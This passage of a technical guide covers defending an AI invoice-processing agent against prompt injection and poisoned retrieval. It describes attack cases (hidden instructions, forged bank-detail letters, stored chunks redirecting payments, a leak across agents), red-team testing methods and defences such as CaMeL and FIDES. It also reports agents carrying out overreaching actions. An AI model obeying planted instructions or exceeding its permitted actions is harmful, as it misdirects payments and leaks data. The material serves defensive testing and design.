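If a clerk's five-minute review costs $4 and catches 80% of bad invoices, the break-even rate q* for a $200 invoice is 2.5%, so manual review saves money only if more than one in 40 such invoices is bad after the automatic checks. For a $5,000 invoice, q* is 0.1%, or one in 1,000. These figures make a strong case for automating the smallest payments, but the $5,000 limit needs much better evidence.

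Lijo also says that a company needs about 3/q audited cases without a single error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q. That means 120 error-free invoices for the $200 group and 3,000 for the $5,000 group. Such an audit covers ordinary mistakes but can't rule out an attacker who starts next month, so automatic payments also need a monthly ceiling for each supplier.

Approving small payments automatically can improve people's decisions about the remaining requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they could be undone. It blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents. This fits the idea that people review requests more carefully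 when they are fewer and more meaningful, although the comparison is loose because plans give people more to object to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Asking a person to approve an agent's actions doesn't guarantee that they will refuse the overreaching ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) let people write their own rules for when an agent had to ask. Of the 148 overreaching actions the agent carried out, users had personally approved 133.

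The clerk should also check a random sample of the small invoices before payment, including ones that passed every check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar mix of targeted and ordinary reviews for US food assistance payments. When reviewers examined only the cases that AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met their error target if the AI flagged every detectable error, and 17 met it if the AI flagged 60%. When reviewers also did ordinary reviews of other cases, those numbers rose to 27 and 25. At the invoice company, reviewing 2% of the 2,700 small invoices would take the clerk four and a half hours a month and could uncover frauds that none of the rules were written to catch.

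## Measuring each stage and ranking the risks

Every check before a payment costs money or takes staff time, so the company needs to know which ones stop attacks on its own workflow. It can find out by sending itself harmless imitations of those attacks.

### Marked test documents

A test document is an invoice or letter from a made-up supplier, containing the kind of false statement or injected instruction a real attacker might use. Its goal has to be harmless but close to a real attacker's, such as getting the agent to propose a payment to an account the company owns. In Chang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o sent phishing links almost every time but hardly ever ran the attacker's program. Whether a model adds a nonsense word to a summary is therefore a poor guide to whether it would redirect a payment.

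Each document also carries a unique marker, such as an invented product name, so that testers can trace it later. An ordinary-looking name works better than a random string, which might trigger a filter or change which invoices the chunk resembles.

The testers email the documents from outside the company, because loading them straight into the vector database would bypass the sender check, the parser and quarantine. The test should use the company's real software, but with a copy of the database and with the payment system in test mode, because a test document in the live database could influence a genuine payment. For each document, the testers record five results separately.

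| Stage | What counts as a yes | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | A chunk with the planted text is in the database | The database's source labels |
| Retrieved | That chunk is among the five for a later invoice | The retrieval log |
| Acted on | The agent's record differs in the way the attacker wanted | The agent's record for the same invoice without the planted text |
| Approved | The approval step accepts the altered record | The approval log |
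| Executed | The payment system would have sent the money | The payment system's test log |

Measuring "acted on" requires the comparison because the agent might have made the same recommendation anyway. Testers should repeat each test several times because the agent's answers can vary. If a log entry is missing, the result is unknown, and counting it as a blocked attack would make the workflow look safer than it is.

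Text inside an invoice reaches the model without going through the database, so when testers plant text there, they replace the first two rows with "passed intake" and check separately whether the text ends up in the agent's note.

### What a single success rate hides

Suppose the testers email 200 letters with a hidden instruction and 200 with forged bank details, and follow each one through a single later invoice.

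| Stage reached | Hidden instruction | Forged bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 200 | 200 |
| Stored | 20 | 190 |
| Retrieved | 16 | 160 |
| Acted on | 8 | 150 |
| Approved | 5 | 5 |
| Executed | 5 | 5 |

Both attacks succeed 2.5% of the time, so a tester who counted only payments would treat them alike. But intake stops 90% of the hidden instructions, while most of the forged bank details reach the approval step. If someone switched off the comparison with the supplier record during a software migration, up to 150 of the forged letters could lead to a payment, compared with 8 of the hidden instructions. If the intake filter failed instead and the later stages performed as before, payments caused by hidden instructions would rise from 5 to 50, and payments caused by forged bank details would barely change.

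A low overall rate can also mean that the test was poor. If the database never returned a clumsily written letter, the company still doesn't know whether the agent would have treated it as true.

Even with separate records, few documents may reach the later stages. Only 16 hidden instructions got to the agent, and 8 of them succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 72%. To narrow that range, the company could send ten times as many letters, or insert the hidden instructions just after retrieval and test the agent by itself.

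### The AI-Q study

NVIDIA and the security company Lakera used this second approach in November 2025. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes their tests of AI-Q, an NVIDIA research assistant. AI-Q follows a fixed sequence in which it searches a vector database and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary with further searches, and writes a report.

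They placed two kinds of probes in the software. Injection probes insert attack text at a chosen point, and evaluation probes score the output at later points. The injection probes put direct attacks in the user's request and indirect attacks in the results returned by the search tools. The evaluation probes scored the first summary, the refined summary and the final report.

Each of the 22 test definitions specified an entry point, the attacker's goal and a way of scoring the result. Eight covered direct attacks and 14 covered indirect ones. Human testers wrote the first attacks for each definition, and Lakera's software produced variations suited to the topic. With 21 attacks per definition and five runs of each, the main analysis covers 2,310 runs and 6,930 scores. The released dataset is larger, with 2,596 security runs without defences and 2,600 with them.

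Scores ran from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full success).

| Type of attack | Mean score at the first summary | Mean score in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Indirect | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Indirect attacks weakened as AI-Q rewrote its material, while direct attacks became very slightly stronger. Ghosh and colleagues write that the two later steps reduced the indirect risk by 68% and 65%, but those reductions would have left a score of about 0.04. The percentages fit the other figures if they are the shares of risk that remained, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 is about 0.17. That would mean each step removed roughly a third of the risk.

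The direct and indirect attacks also had different goals, so the entry point may not explain all of the difference in results. Half of the direct tests asked for information about making methamphetamine, a topic that would run through the whole report. Many of the indirect tests tried to add a link or phrase unrelated to the report, which a later rewrite could easily drop.

A mean score isn't a success rate, because it includes partial successes. In one test, the planted text asked for a link containing the user's details, and AI-Q scored 0.5 if it added the link and 1 if it also filled in the details. At least one attack succeeded fully for 19 of the 22 definitions, including some with very low mean scores.

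Ghosh and colleagues then changed the final step's system prompt to tell AI-Q not to include unrelated links or phrases. In the tests they repeated, the mean score fell by about half, but at least one attack in every test still scored 1. A supplier who can keep sending invoices can try many attacks, so the highest score matters more than the mean. They didn't measure whether the new prompt made ordinary reports worse.

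A language model did much of the scoring. Its scores matched human labels exactly on 76.8% of a sample of 99 reports and were within half a point on 98%. Its average score was 0.27, against 0.30 for the human labels, so the published scores may be a little too low. The invoice company can avoid most of this problem because ordinary code can check whether a proposed payment contains the test account number.

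The invoice company has less reason to expect attacks to fade. Its agent writes one short record in one step, and the account number has its own field, so no later rewrite would remove it. AI-Q resisted one of the two tests that planted false facts in every run, but that test was medical, and a model learns a good deal about medicine in training and nothing about Marlow Print's bank account.

The study also leaves out retrieval and approval, which the company needs to measure. The indirect attacks started after retrieval, so the scores don't measure how often a database would return the planted text. AI-Q's tools could only read, and no approval step followed the report.

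To adapt the method, the company could insert a forged letter into the five chunks for a Marlow invoice. It would then check for the test account number in the agent's record, the approved payment and the note written back to the database.

### Injection rates for current models

Until the company has its own results, it may want to use a model developer's published rate for the agent stage. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41% against that model and 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

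The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of single attempts that succeeded, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time. The model is far more resistant if 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded.

Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards, had the lowest attack rate yet seen on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but was broadly comparable to its predecessors across tests of malicious attacks on agents. These results date from June. Anthropic published a system card for Fable 5.1 in September, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another version in November. A company should look for the attack rate of the exact version it runs.

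A team deploying an agent should also look for test results from a task like its own. In the figures VentureBeat reported, Opus 4.6 resisted injection far better in a coding environment than in a graphical interface, and neither setting resembles an accounts department. Even the coding result, in which no attack succeeded, leaves some doubt, because 200 independent failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. Injection tests also don't cover false facts like those in Li's altered Office files.

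A filter's published results can greatly overstate how well it works against adaptive attacks. Munir and colleagues' first two checks and the simpler detector that looks for copied questions did far worse once attackers stopped copying the question. Ghosh and colleagues therefore treat a fixed set of attacks as a baseline check, not proof of security.

The company can allow for this by running its tests in rounds. After each round, the testers learn which documents got through and revise the rest. If the filter lets through 5% of the test documents in the first round and 50% in the fifth, 50% is the better estimate for a determined attacker. The 5% figure is closer for a criminal who sends one standard email to thousands of companies.

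### Risk matrices

With or without measurements, the company has to decide which risk to work on first. A common tool is a risk matrix, which combines a score for impact with a score for likelihood. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that CSA's addendum keeps the principle of starting with a risk assessment. The addendum uses a risk matrix for its examples, and it scores poisoned RAG in Onboarder, the agent that helps an organisation take on clients, at 4 for impact and 3 for likelihood.

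A matrix needs no test data, and discussing whether to score an impact 3 or 4 can bring out facts that engineers don't know. For example, a clerk might point out that the bank can sometimes recall a payment on the same day.

However, each score covers a wide range. Suppose a company defines impact 4 as a loss of $10,000 to $100,000, and likelihood 3 as one to twelve times a year. Two risks could then share a cell even though one costs $10,000 a year and the other $1.2 million. Some companies multiply the scores, which would give Onboarder's risk a 12. A risk with impact 3 and likelihood 4 would also get a 12, but the two risks may not be equally serious, because the scores are only ranks.

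The matrix also doesn't show where an attack could stop. A likelihood of 3 might mean that poisoned text rarely gets into the database, or that it gets in often and a reviewer catches most of it, and these two situations require different work.

### CVSS and its extension for agents

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The score reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires and what damage it does. Ghosh and colleagues consider CVSS suitable for ordinary security flaws but insufficient for agents, because a small weakness in one component can harm people elsewhere in the system.

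OWASP is developing an extension called AIVSS, which raises the CVSS score according to what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools and persistent memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated a working attack, and 0.5 if the attack is theoretical. M is 1 if mitigation is weak or absent, 0.83 if it is partial, and 0.67 if it is strong.

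In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the RAG database of a public relations agent, which then leaks internal data. The CVSS score is 5.8 and F is 7.5, so the uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1. The final score is 8.9, which moves the flaw from medium to high. When the uplift is large, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw. That would be sound advice for the invoice agent too, because no patch can control what suppliers write in their letters.

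The formula is less useful for deciding what to do first. All ten of OWASP's worked examples end up high or critical, although four started as medium or low. OWASP also tells readers not to average the scores and to treat scores within a severity band as equal, so the ten examples fall into only two priority groups.

Strong mitigation can reduce a score by at most 33%, so the poisoned database would still score 5.9 even with excellent controls. OWASP chose this limit by judgement, because no control can remove all the risk from an unpredictable agent, and calls it provisional. The reasoning is sound, but a control that prevents 98% of losses could get the same multiplier as one that prevents 60%.

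AIVSS makes sense for reporting an agent's flaws to a security team that already uses CVSS. It doesn't estimate how much money a check would save.

### A chain of probabilities

An estimate in dollars can come from multiplying the probabilities of the stages that an attack has to pass:

P(wrong payment) = P(passes intake) × P(agent acts on it, given that it passed) × P(approved, given that the agent acted on it)

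In this example with invented inputs, a malicious invoice passes intake half the time, the agent acts on 10% of those that pass, and the approval step accepts half of the resulting wrong proposals. The chance of a wrong payment is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.5%. At $4,800 per wrong payment, the expected loss per malicious invoice is $120. The approval figure is optimistic, because the company's current rule for small invoices accepts the agent's recommendation. If the rule stopped none of the wrong proposals, the expected loss would be $240.

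An attacker who sends 20 such invoices, each with an independent 2.5% chance, succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.025)²⁰ ≈ 39.7%

A stored letter can do more damage with less effort. Suppose a criminal writes that a collection firm now receives payments for many of the company's suppliers. The letter has the same 50% chance of passing intake. If it passes, the database returns its chunk for 4% of the month's 3,000 invoices, or 120. The expected number of wrong payments is 0.5 × 120 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 3, and the expected monthly loss is $14,400. If staff discover that the chunk is in the database, the 50% chance of stopping it at intake no longer applies, so the expected monthly loss doubles to $28,800 for as long as it stays there.

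If the company adds an independent check of the account number and only 1% of wrong proposals get approved, the expected monthly loss from the letter falls from $14,400 to $288.

The 10% figure for the agent might be reasonable for an injected instruction, but a model could accept a plausible false fact far more often. The table compares 10% with 90%.

| Attack | Agent acts on it | Expected loss if approval passes 50% | Expected loss if approval passes 1% |
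|---|---|---|---|
| One malicious invoice | 10% | $120 | $2.40 |
| One malicious invoice | 90% | $1,080 | $21.60 |
| One letter, over a month | 10% | $14,400 | $288 |
| One letter, over a month | 90% | $129,600 | $2,592 |

A single convincing letter still costs $2,592 a month in the last row, even with a check that stops 99% of the wrong payments.

### When cases depend on each other

The 39.7% assumes that the attack succeeds or fails independently on each of the 20 invoices. If all 20 contain the same text, the agent might always act on it or never. Suppose 10% of attack texts always work on the agent and the rest never do, while intake and approval still vary from one invoice to the next. The chance of at least one success in 20 then falls to about 10%. The expected loss for the whole batch is still $2,400, because a text that works on the agent succeeds on about five of the 20 invoices.

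Real attempts show this kind of dependence. A single attempt against Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, about eight would have given a 79% chance of at least one success, but in Anthropic's test it took 200 to reach 78.6%. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack and others very hard, so repeated failures suggested that the next attempt would fail too.

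For the stored letter, the same dependence makes a bad month much worse. If the agent's decisions on the 120 invoices are independent, the letter has a 50% chance of getting in and then causes about six wrong payments, costing $28,800. If the agent either always acts on the letter or never does, there is a 95% chance of no loss and a 5% chance of about 60 wrong payments, costing $288,000. The average loss is $14,400 in both cases. A company that could absorb the smaller loss might not survive the larger one, so it should record a plausible worst month beside each average. A monthly ceiling on automatic payments would limit the loss in that month even if the company had misjudged the probabilities.

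### When stages depend on each other

Dependence between stages can change the average itself. Suppose half of the attackers' invoices contain crude instructions and half contain subtle ones. Intake passes 10% of the crude ones and 90% of the subtle ones, which averages 50%. The agent acts on 10% overall, but there are two ways to reach that average:

| What the agent acts on | Share of all invoices that pass intake and mislead the agent | Expected loss per invoice |
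|---|---|---|
| 2% of crude instructions, 18% of subtle ones | 8.2% | About $197 |
| 18% of crude instructions, 2% of subtle ones | 1.8% | About $43 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 5% and the original $120, which is wrong in both cases. To get the right figure, testers have to measure the agent on documents that have passed intake. Similarly, if testers use injection probes that the intake filter would have stopped, they measure the agent's response to an attack it wouldn't encounter.

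The approval probability must also come from cases in which the agent was actually misled, because a reviewer may read the same corrupted letter as the agent.

### Uncertain inputs

Most companies will have a range for each input instead of a single figure. Suppose intake passes 30% to 70% of malicious invoices, the agent acts on 2% to 30% of those, and approval accepts 30% to 80% of the wrong proposals. The expected loss per invoice is about $9 with all the low values and about $806 with all the high values. Reporting $120 without that range would be misleading.

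Another hundred tests of the agent would improve the estimate more than another hundred tests of intake, because the agent's range is the widest. Its highest value is 15 times its lowest, while the highest value in each of the other two ranges is less than three times the lowest. If 10 of the hundred agent tests succeeded, the agent's plausible range would shrink to roughly 6% to 17%.

The probability of being attacked is usually harder to estimate than any of these. The chain gives the loss per invoice or letter an attacker sends, so comparing two paths over a year also requires the number of attempts. Suppose the company receives ten malicious invoices a month and one malicious letter every ten years, and the letter stays in the database for three months. The invoices cost an average of $1,200 a month. The letter costs $43,200 over its three months, or $360 a month averaged over the decade.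 If a letter like this arrived every year, the average would be $3,600 a month, and the letter would rank above the invoices.

Quarantine records give a rough count of clumsy attempts but miss attacks that look like ordinary documents. The company can instead calculate how frequent an attack would have to be to change the risk ranking. Here, the letter moves above the invoices if such letters arrive more often than once every three years. The finance director may not know the true frequency but may well have an opinion about whether it is above that threshold.

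### Which stage carries the greatest risk

The probability chain can't rank the stages by itself, because halving any one of the pass rate at intake, the agent's error rate or the approval rate halves the overall probability. The ranking has to depend on how far the company can realistically reduce each stage's probability, how many attack paths go through that stage and how many cases one failure there affects.

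The argument for ranking intake first is that most outsiders can attack only by sending a document, and anything stopped at intake can't affect the agent, the database or the clerk. Intake should rank first when harm can occur before any approval, for example if the agent replies to emails by itself or a malicious file can take over the parser, and when the approver has little to compare the document with. A company that screens job applications, for instance, has no record of what a candidate did ten years ago, so a later check may be no better informed than the first. However, intake checks can't detect a false detail that looks ordinary, such as the altered account number on Marlow's invoice.

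The case for ranking the database first is that a letter stored there keeps causing losses until someone finds it. In the example, one letter has 120 times the expected monthly loss of one invoice. Over six months, the letter's expected loss reaches $86,400, even though the company had a 50% chance of rejecting it at the start. The database should rank first when a chunk can affect many people's cases, when the agent's notes repeat what it read, or when errors take a long time to surface.

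Much of that loss comes from the letter affecting invoices other than Marlow's. If a permission filter limited a forged Marlow letter to Marlow's own two invoices a month, its expected monthly loss would be $240 instead of $14,400. The database could still rank first for confidentiality. Baker McKenzie lists sensitive data disclosure and rogue actions as the two primary risks of agentic systems, and a payment check doesn't stop the agent from showing Marlow's prices to someone who shouldn't see them.

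The argument for prioritising approval is its impact, since every payment goes through this step, whether the false information came from an email, a stored letter or an employee who edited the payment policy. Approval should rank first when an action is expensive or hard to reverse and the approver could check it against independent records but currently doesn't.

That describes the invoice workflow, so its approval step comes first. The current rule relies on the agent's recommendation, although the company already has a confirmed account number for each established supplier. Checking the recommendation against that number would reduce the loss from both malicious invoices and stored letters. Intake filters would have to stop 99% of attacks, including ordinary-looking lies, to reach the same figure for the letter, $288 a month.

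Once that check works, the database becomes the largest remaining risk. A false note could still lead the agent to hold honest suppliers' invoices, and a confidential clause could still appear in the clerk's summary. The approval step can't prevent either, because neither results in a payment. For a new supplier, approval remains the largest risk until someone has confirmed the supplier's account by phone.

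## Choosing controls and judging whether the threat model is complete

A check on the account number removes most of the expected loss from a forged letter, but it covers only one field of one action. To choose controls for the rest of the workflow, a company can follow David C's advice to assume that some injection will eventually succeed and ask what it could then do. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* recommends also assuming that the model will eventually make mistakes.

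The assumption also makes testing easier, because a tester doesn't have to find an invoice that fools the model. The tester can replace the model with a file of hand-written answers, each as harmful as the format allows, and see what the rest of the software does with them. In the original invoice workflow, an answer that recommends paying $5,000 to a stranger's account releases the money. That result doesn't depend on the model, so it still holds after the company switches to a better one.

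### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its job requires. The team lists what each component does, gives each one its own login, and removes every permission its job doesn't require. The parser needs to read only one file. The model needs no login, because ordinary code can pass it the text and collect its answer. Only the payment component needs access to the bank.

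GitHub has built a product this way for agents that work on code. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the components of its automated jobs share one virtual machine, where every process can read access keys in settings files. An injected instruction could make an agent read those keys, so GitHub set out to give its agents no access to secrets. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a draft from October, the agent is also read-only. It requests operations in a structured form, and a separate component with the necessary permissions carries them out.

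Permission to read can be dangerous too. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a vendor's guide, describes GitLost, a proof of concept that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. In it, a public post steered a GitHub workflow agent that could read private code repositories and publish comments. GitHub's other safeguards didn't make up for the login's excessive read access. The invoice company would have the same weakness if the model could search every supplier's contract while handling one supplier's invoice.

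Some component still has to be able to pay invoices, so the company also has to control what can set that component off.

### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the steps and can use tools, but never reads text from outsiders. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Its answer goes into a named variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents, so a sentence in an email can't add a step to the plan.

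An injection can still change a value that the plan uses. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) recounts an example from Google DeepMind in which a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An injection in the notes makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the agent follows its plan exactly but sends the document to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked example of a similar leak, in which the quarantined model quotes private notes in a reply that the plan then sends.

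DeepMind's design, CaMeL, adds checks on the values:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, before the system reads any outside text.
2. An interpreter (software that runs the program line by line) calls the tools, and sends outside text to the quarantined model when the program needs something from it.
3. The interpreter labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, explains that the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
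4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

In the example with Bob, the policy could allow known addresses and ask the user about any other address that came from the notes.

CaMeL is one of several ways to apply the same principle. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict version of it, in which untrusted input must be unable to trigger a consequential action once an agent has taken it in. The paper describes six patterns, which an accounts department might use as follows.

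| Pattern | How it works | Possible use with invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A clerk types a request, and the model picks one of ten standard searches |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | The steps for every invoice stay the same, whatever the invoice contains |
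| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers | Marlow Print's invoice can't affect how the model reads Dalby Cleaning's |
| Dual LLM | A planner handles outside values only by name | An agent files a supplier's letter without its planner reading it |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | An agent handles a clerk's unusual request, as in CaMeL |
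| Context minimisation | The software removes the original request before the model writes its reply | Wording in a request can't affect the reply |

To illustrate map-reduce, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches a user's files for the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but could have done the same by writing a real invoice. In their example of screening job applicants, a candidate can similarly improve their own ranking but can't give the model instructions about other candidates. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue these points case by case and don't measure success rates. They also recommend combining patterns, since no single one is likely to cover every threat.

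### Tracking labels at run time

The taint rule that a team applies on paper can also run in software, where it is usually called information-flow control. Costa and colleagues built FIDES, which does this. Unlike CaMeL, which fixes its program in advance, FIDES lets the planner choose each step after seeing the result of the last. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than anything the planner has seen, FIDES hides the data in a variable. The planner can query a quarantined model about the data and require an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The planner can also open the variable, but from then on its actions count as untrusted.

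Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, including a bank. Without checks before tool calls, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, so the complete protection came from the checks. Hiding data let FIDES complete more tasks with the checks on. In the banking tasks, the checks cut the basic agent's success rate from 98.8% to 37.5%, while FIDES's rate with the checks was 52.5%. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent.

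Labels can protect confidentiality as well. If a text draws on two documents, only people who may read both may read the text. Suppose that Marlow's contract has the readers {company, Marlow} and a rival's invoice has {company, rival}. A summary based on both has the label

{company, Marlow} ∩ {company, rival} = {company}

The clerk may read that summary, but a label-checking email tool would refuse to send it to the rival.

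A refusal can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker who sees the contents of a refused request can learn about the private data behind it. Seeing only which tool the system refused to use reveals nothing. When the company holds an invoice, its automatic reply should therefore tell the supplier about the hold without quoting the record the invoice failed to match.

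Developers can now try these methods in commercial software. In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The post also describes limitations. The framework treats any unlabelled tool as trusted and public, and once untrusted text enters the model's context, everything afterwards in that run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the text. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on a version for the coding agent Copilot CLI, which so far covers only some tools.

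### What the protection costs

Published results differ on how much these designs reduce task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a much larger loss. In its rerun, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to connect CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which may have affected its score.

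How much CaMeL reduces task success depends heavily on the model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran groups of CaMeL agents on 112 multi-step professional tasks with five models. CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss is probably shrinking as models get better at planning, though 13 points is still a lot for a general assistant.

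The type of work matters too, because a plan has to cover everything the agent might encounter. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a computer through its screen averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. Paying an invoice takes the same few steps each time, so it should be among the easiest tasks to protect.

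Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that benchmarks give an undefended agent credit for every task it finishes, although in practice it would often have to stop and ask a person for approval. They therefore counted the approvals agents needed. Using the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals for the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. The agent that always asks could complete 24.3% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA, their extension of FIDES. PRUDENTIA did better than FIDES because its planner knows the policies and avoids steps that would break them.

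They assume a person would catch every attack, but the experiments on approval requests show otherwise. That only strengthens the case for sending people fewer requests.

PRUDENTIA lets the user endorse a document, which marks it as trusted, so a colleague's email with ten tasks needs one decision instead of ten. This would be risky for invoices, because a clerk who endorsed a forged letter from Marlow would also mark the criminal's account number as trusted.

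### Where the protection stops

All these designs allow outsiders to supply some values, and those values can be false. Costa et al. describe an agent that summarises emails and sends the summary to a colleague. An instruction in one email can't make the agent send anything else, but it can make the summary empty. A stricter policy could require every value in a tool call to be trusted. For invoices, that would mean taking the amount from a purchase order.

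Kolluri and colleagues point out that information-flow control also doesn't prevent a model from inventing facts or misunderstanding its task. If the agent misreads Marlow's $59 hourly rate as $95, every label may still be correct, so the control can miss the error.

Protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another summarised the results, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the summary. The summarising agent pasted the summary into its request to the sending agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

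Their remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels and have software reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with separate channels. If the invoice company bought a second agent to handle payments, it would need the same separate channels between the two agents.

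### The redesigned invoice workflow

Every invoice needs the same steps, so the company doesn't need a model to plan them. Its developers can write the plan once, as ordinary code, and use a model only for reading. The new workflow would run like this:

1. **Intake.** Code checks the email and its attachment as before and keeps the original file.
2. **Reading.** A model with no tools and no access to the database receives one document. It fills in the supplier, invoice number, date, currency, amount, account number and purchase order number.
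3. **Format check.** Code rejects anything that doesn't fit. The supplier must come from the company's list, and an invoice number may contain at most 20 letters and digits. No field accepts sentences.
4. **Lookup.** Code uses the supplier and order number, not a similarity search, to fetch the purchase order, the delivery record and the confirmed bank account.
5. **Decision.** Code matches the payment against those records and either approves it or sends it to the clerk. Payments always go to the confirmed account. The account number on the invoice serves only to reveal a mismatch.
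6. **Record.** Code writes a note from the checked fields and stores it separately, where clerks and auditors can search it but the reading model can't.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes another system with a similar restriction, in which the quarantined model can return only yes-or-no values, numbers, fixed choices and dates. Invoice numbers require a slightly looser restriction, but the danger is small as long as no other model reads them.

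Supplier letters go into their own store for the clerk to consult. If Marlow announces a new hourly rate, the clerk confirms it and enters it in a table of rates. The clerk can still search the vector database for a policy paragraph or an old letter, with the results shown as plain text.

A tester can now repeat the test with hand-written answers. The most harmful answer names a different supplier and one of its unpaid orders. The code would then pay a real supplier, into its confirmed account, for work that an employee has signed for. When that supplier's invoice arrived, the order would have no balance left, so the invoice would go to the clerk. This would be a nuisance, but the attacker would gain nothing unless they were that supplier, in which case the company already owed them the money.

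The redesign makes the workflow less flexible, because the form has no field for unusual details. An invoice that includes a discount agreed by phone, for example, will tend to fail the match. If the share of invoices that need sorting out rose from 5% to 8%, and each took ten minutes, the extra work would be 15 hours a month. The company could reduce this work by adding fields for the most common cases.

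### The three attack paths again

The redesign affects each of the original attack paths differently. The table adds one fraud that it doesn't prevent.

| Attack path | Status | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in an invoice gets the agent to recommend payment for work that nobody did | Closed, because the form has no recommendation and code requires an order and a delivery record | An employee could sign for work that never happened |
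| A forged letter redirects Marlow's payment | Narrowed, because no letter can change the account that the code uses | An employee could change the supplier record without phoning Marlow |
| A rival's invoice leads the company to reveal Marlow's prices | Narrowed, because code no longer fetches Marlow's contract for the rival's invoice | The clerk could look up Marlow's rate and mention it in an email |
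| Marlow bills for 12 hours after working ten | Still open | The office manager has to notice before signing |

A path counts as closed only while the code works as described. If someone later adds a "comments" field and passes its contents to a second model, the first path may reopen.

In the other three rows, the remaining risk lies with an employee, and changing the agent's software wouldn't remove it. The company could require two people to change a bank account, or have the office manager record the technician's arrival and departure.

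### Filters and training beside architectural limits

The case for better-trained models is good. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5, compared with 36.1% for the older GPT-4.1. A company gets that improvement by changing models, without writing policies or giving up flexibility. Developers can also respond to new attacks. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, OpenAI retrains its browser agent whenever its automated attackers find a new class of successful attack.

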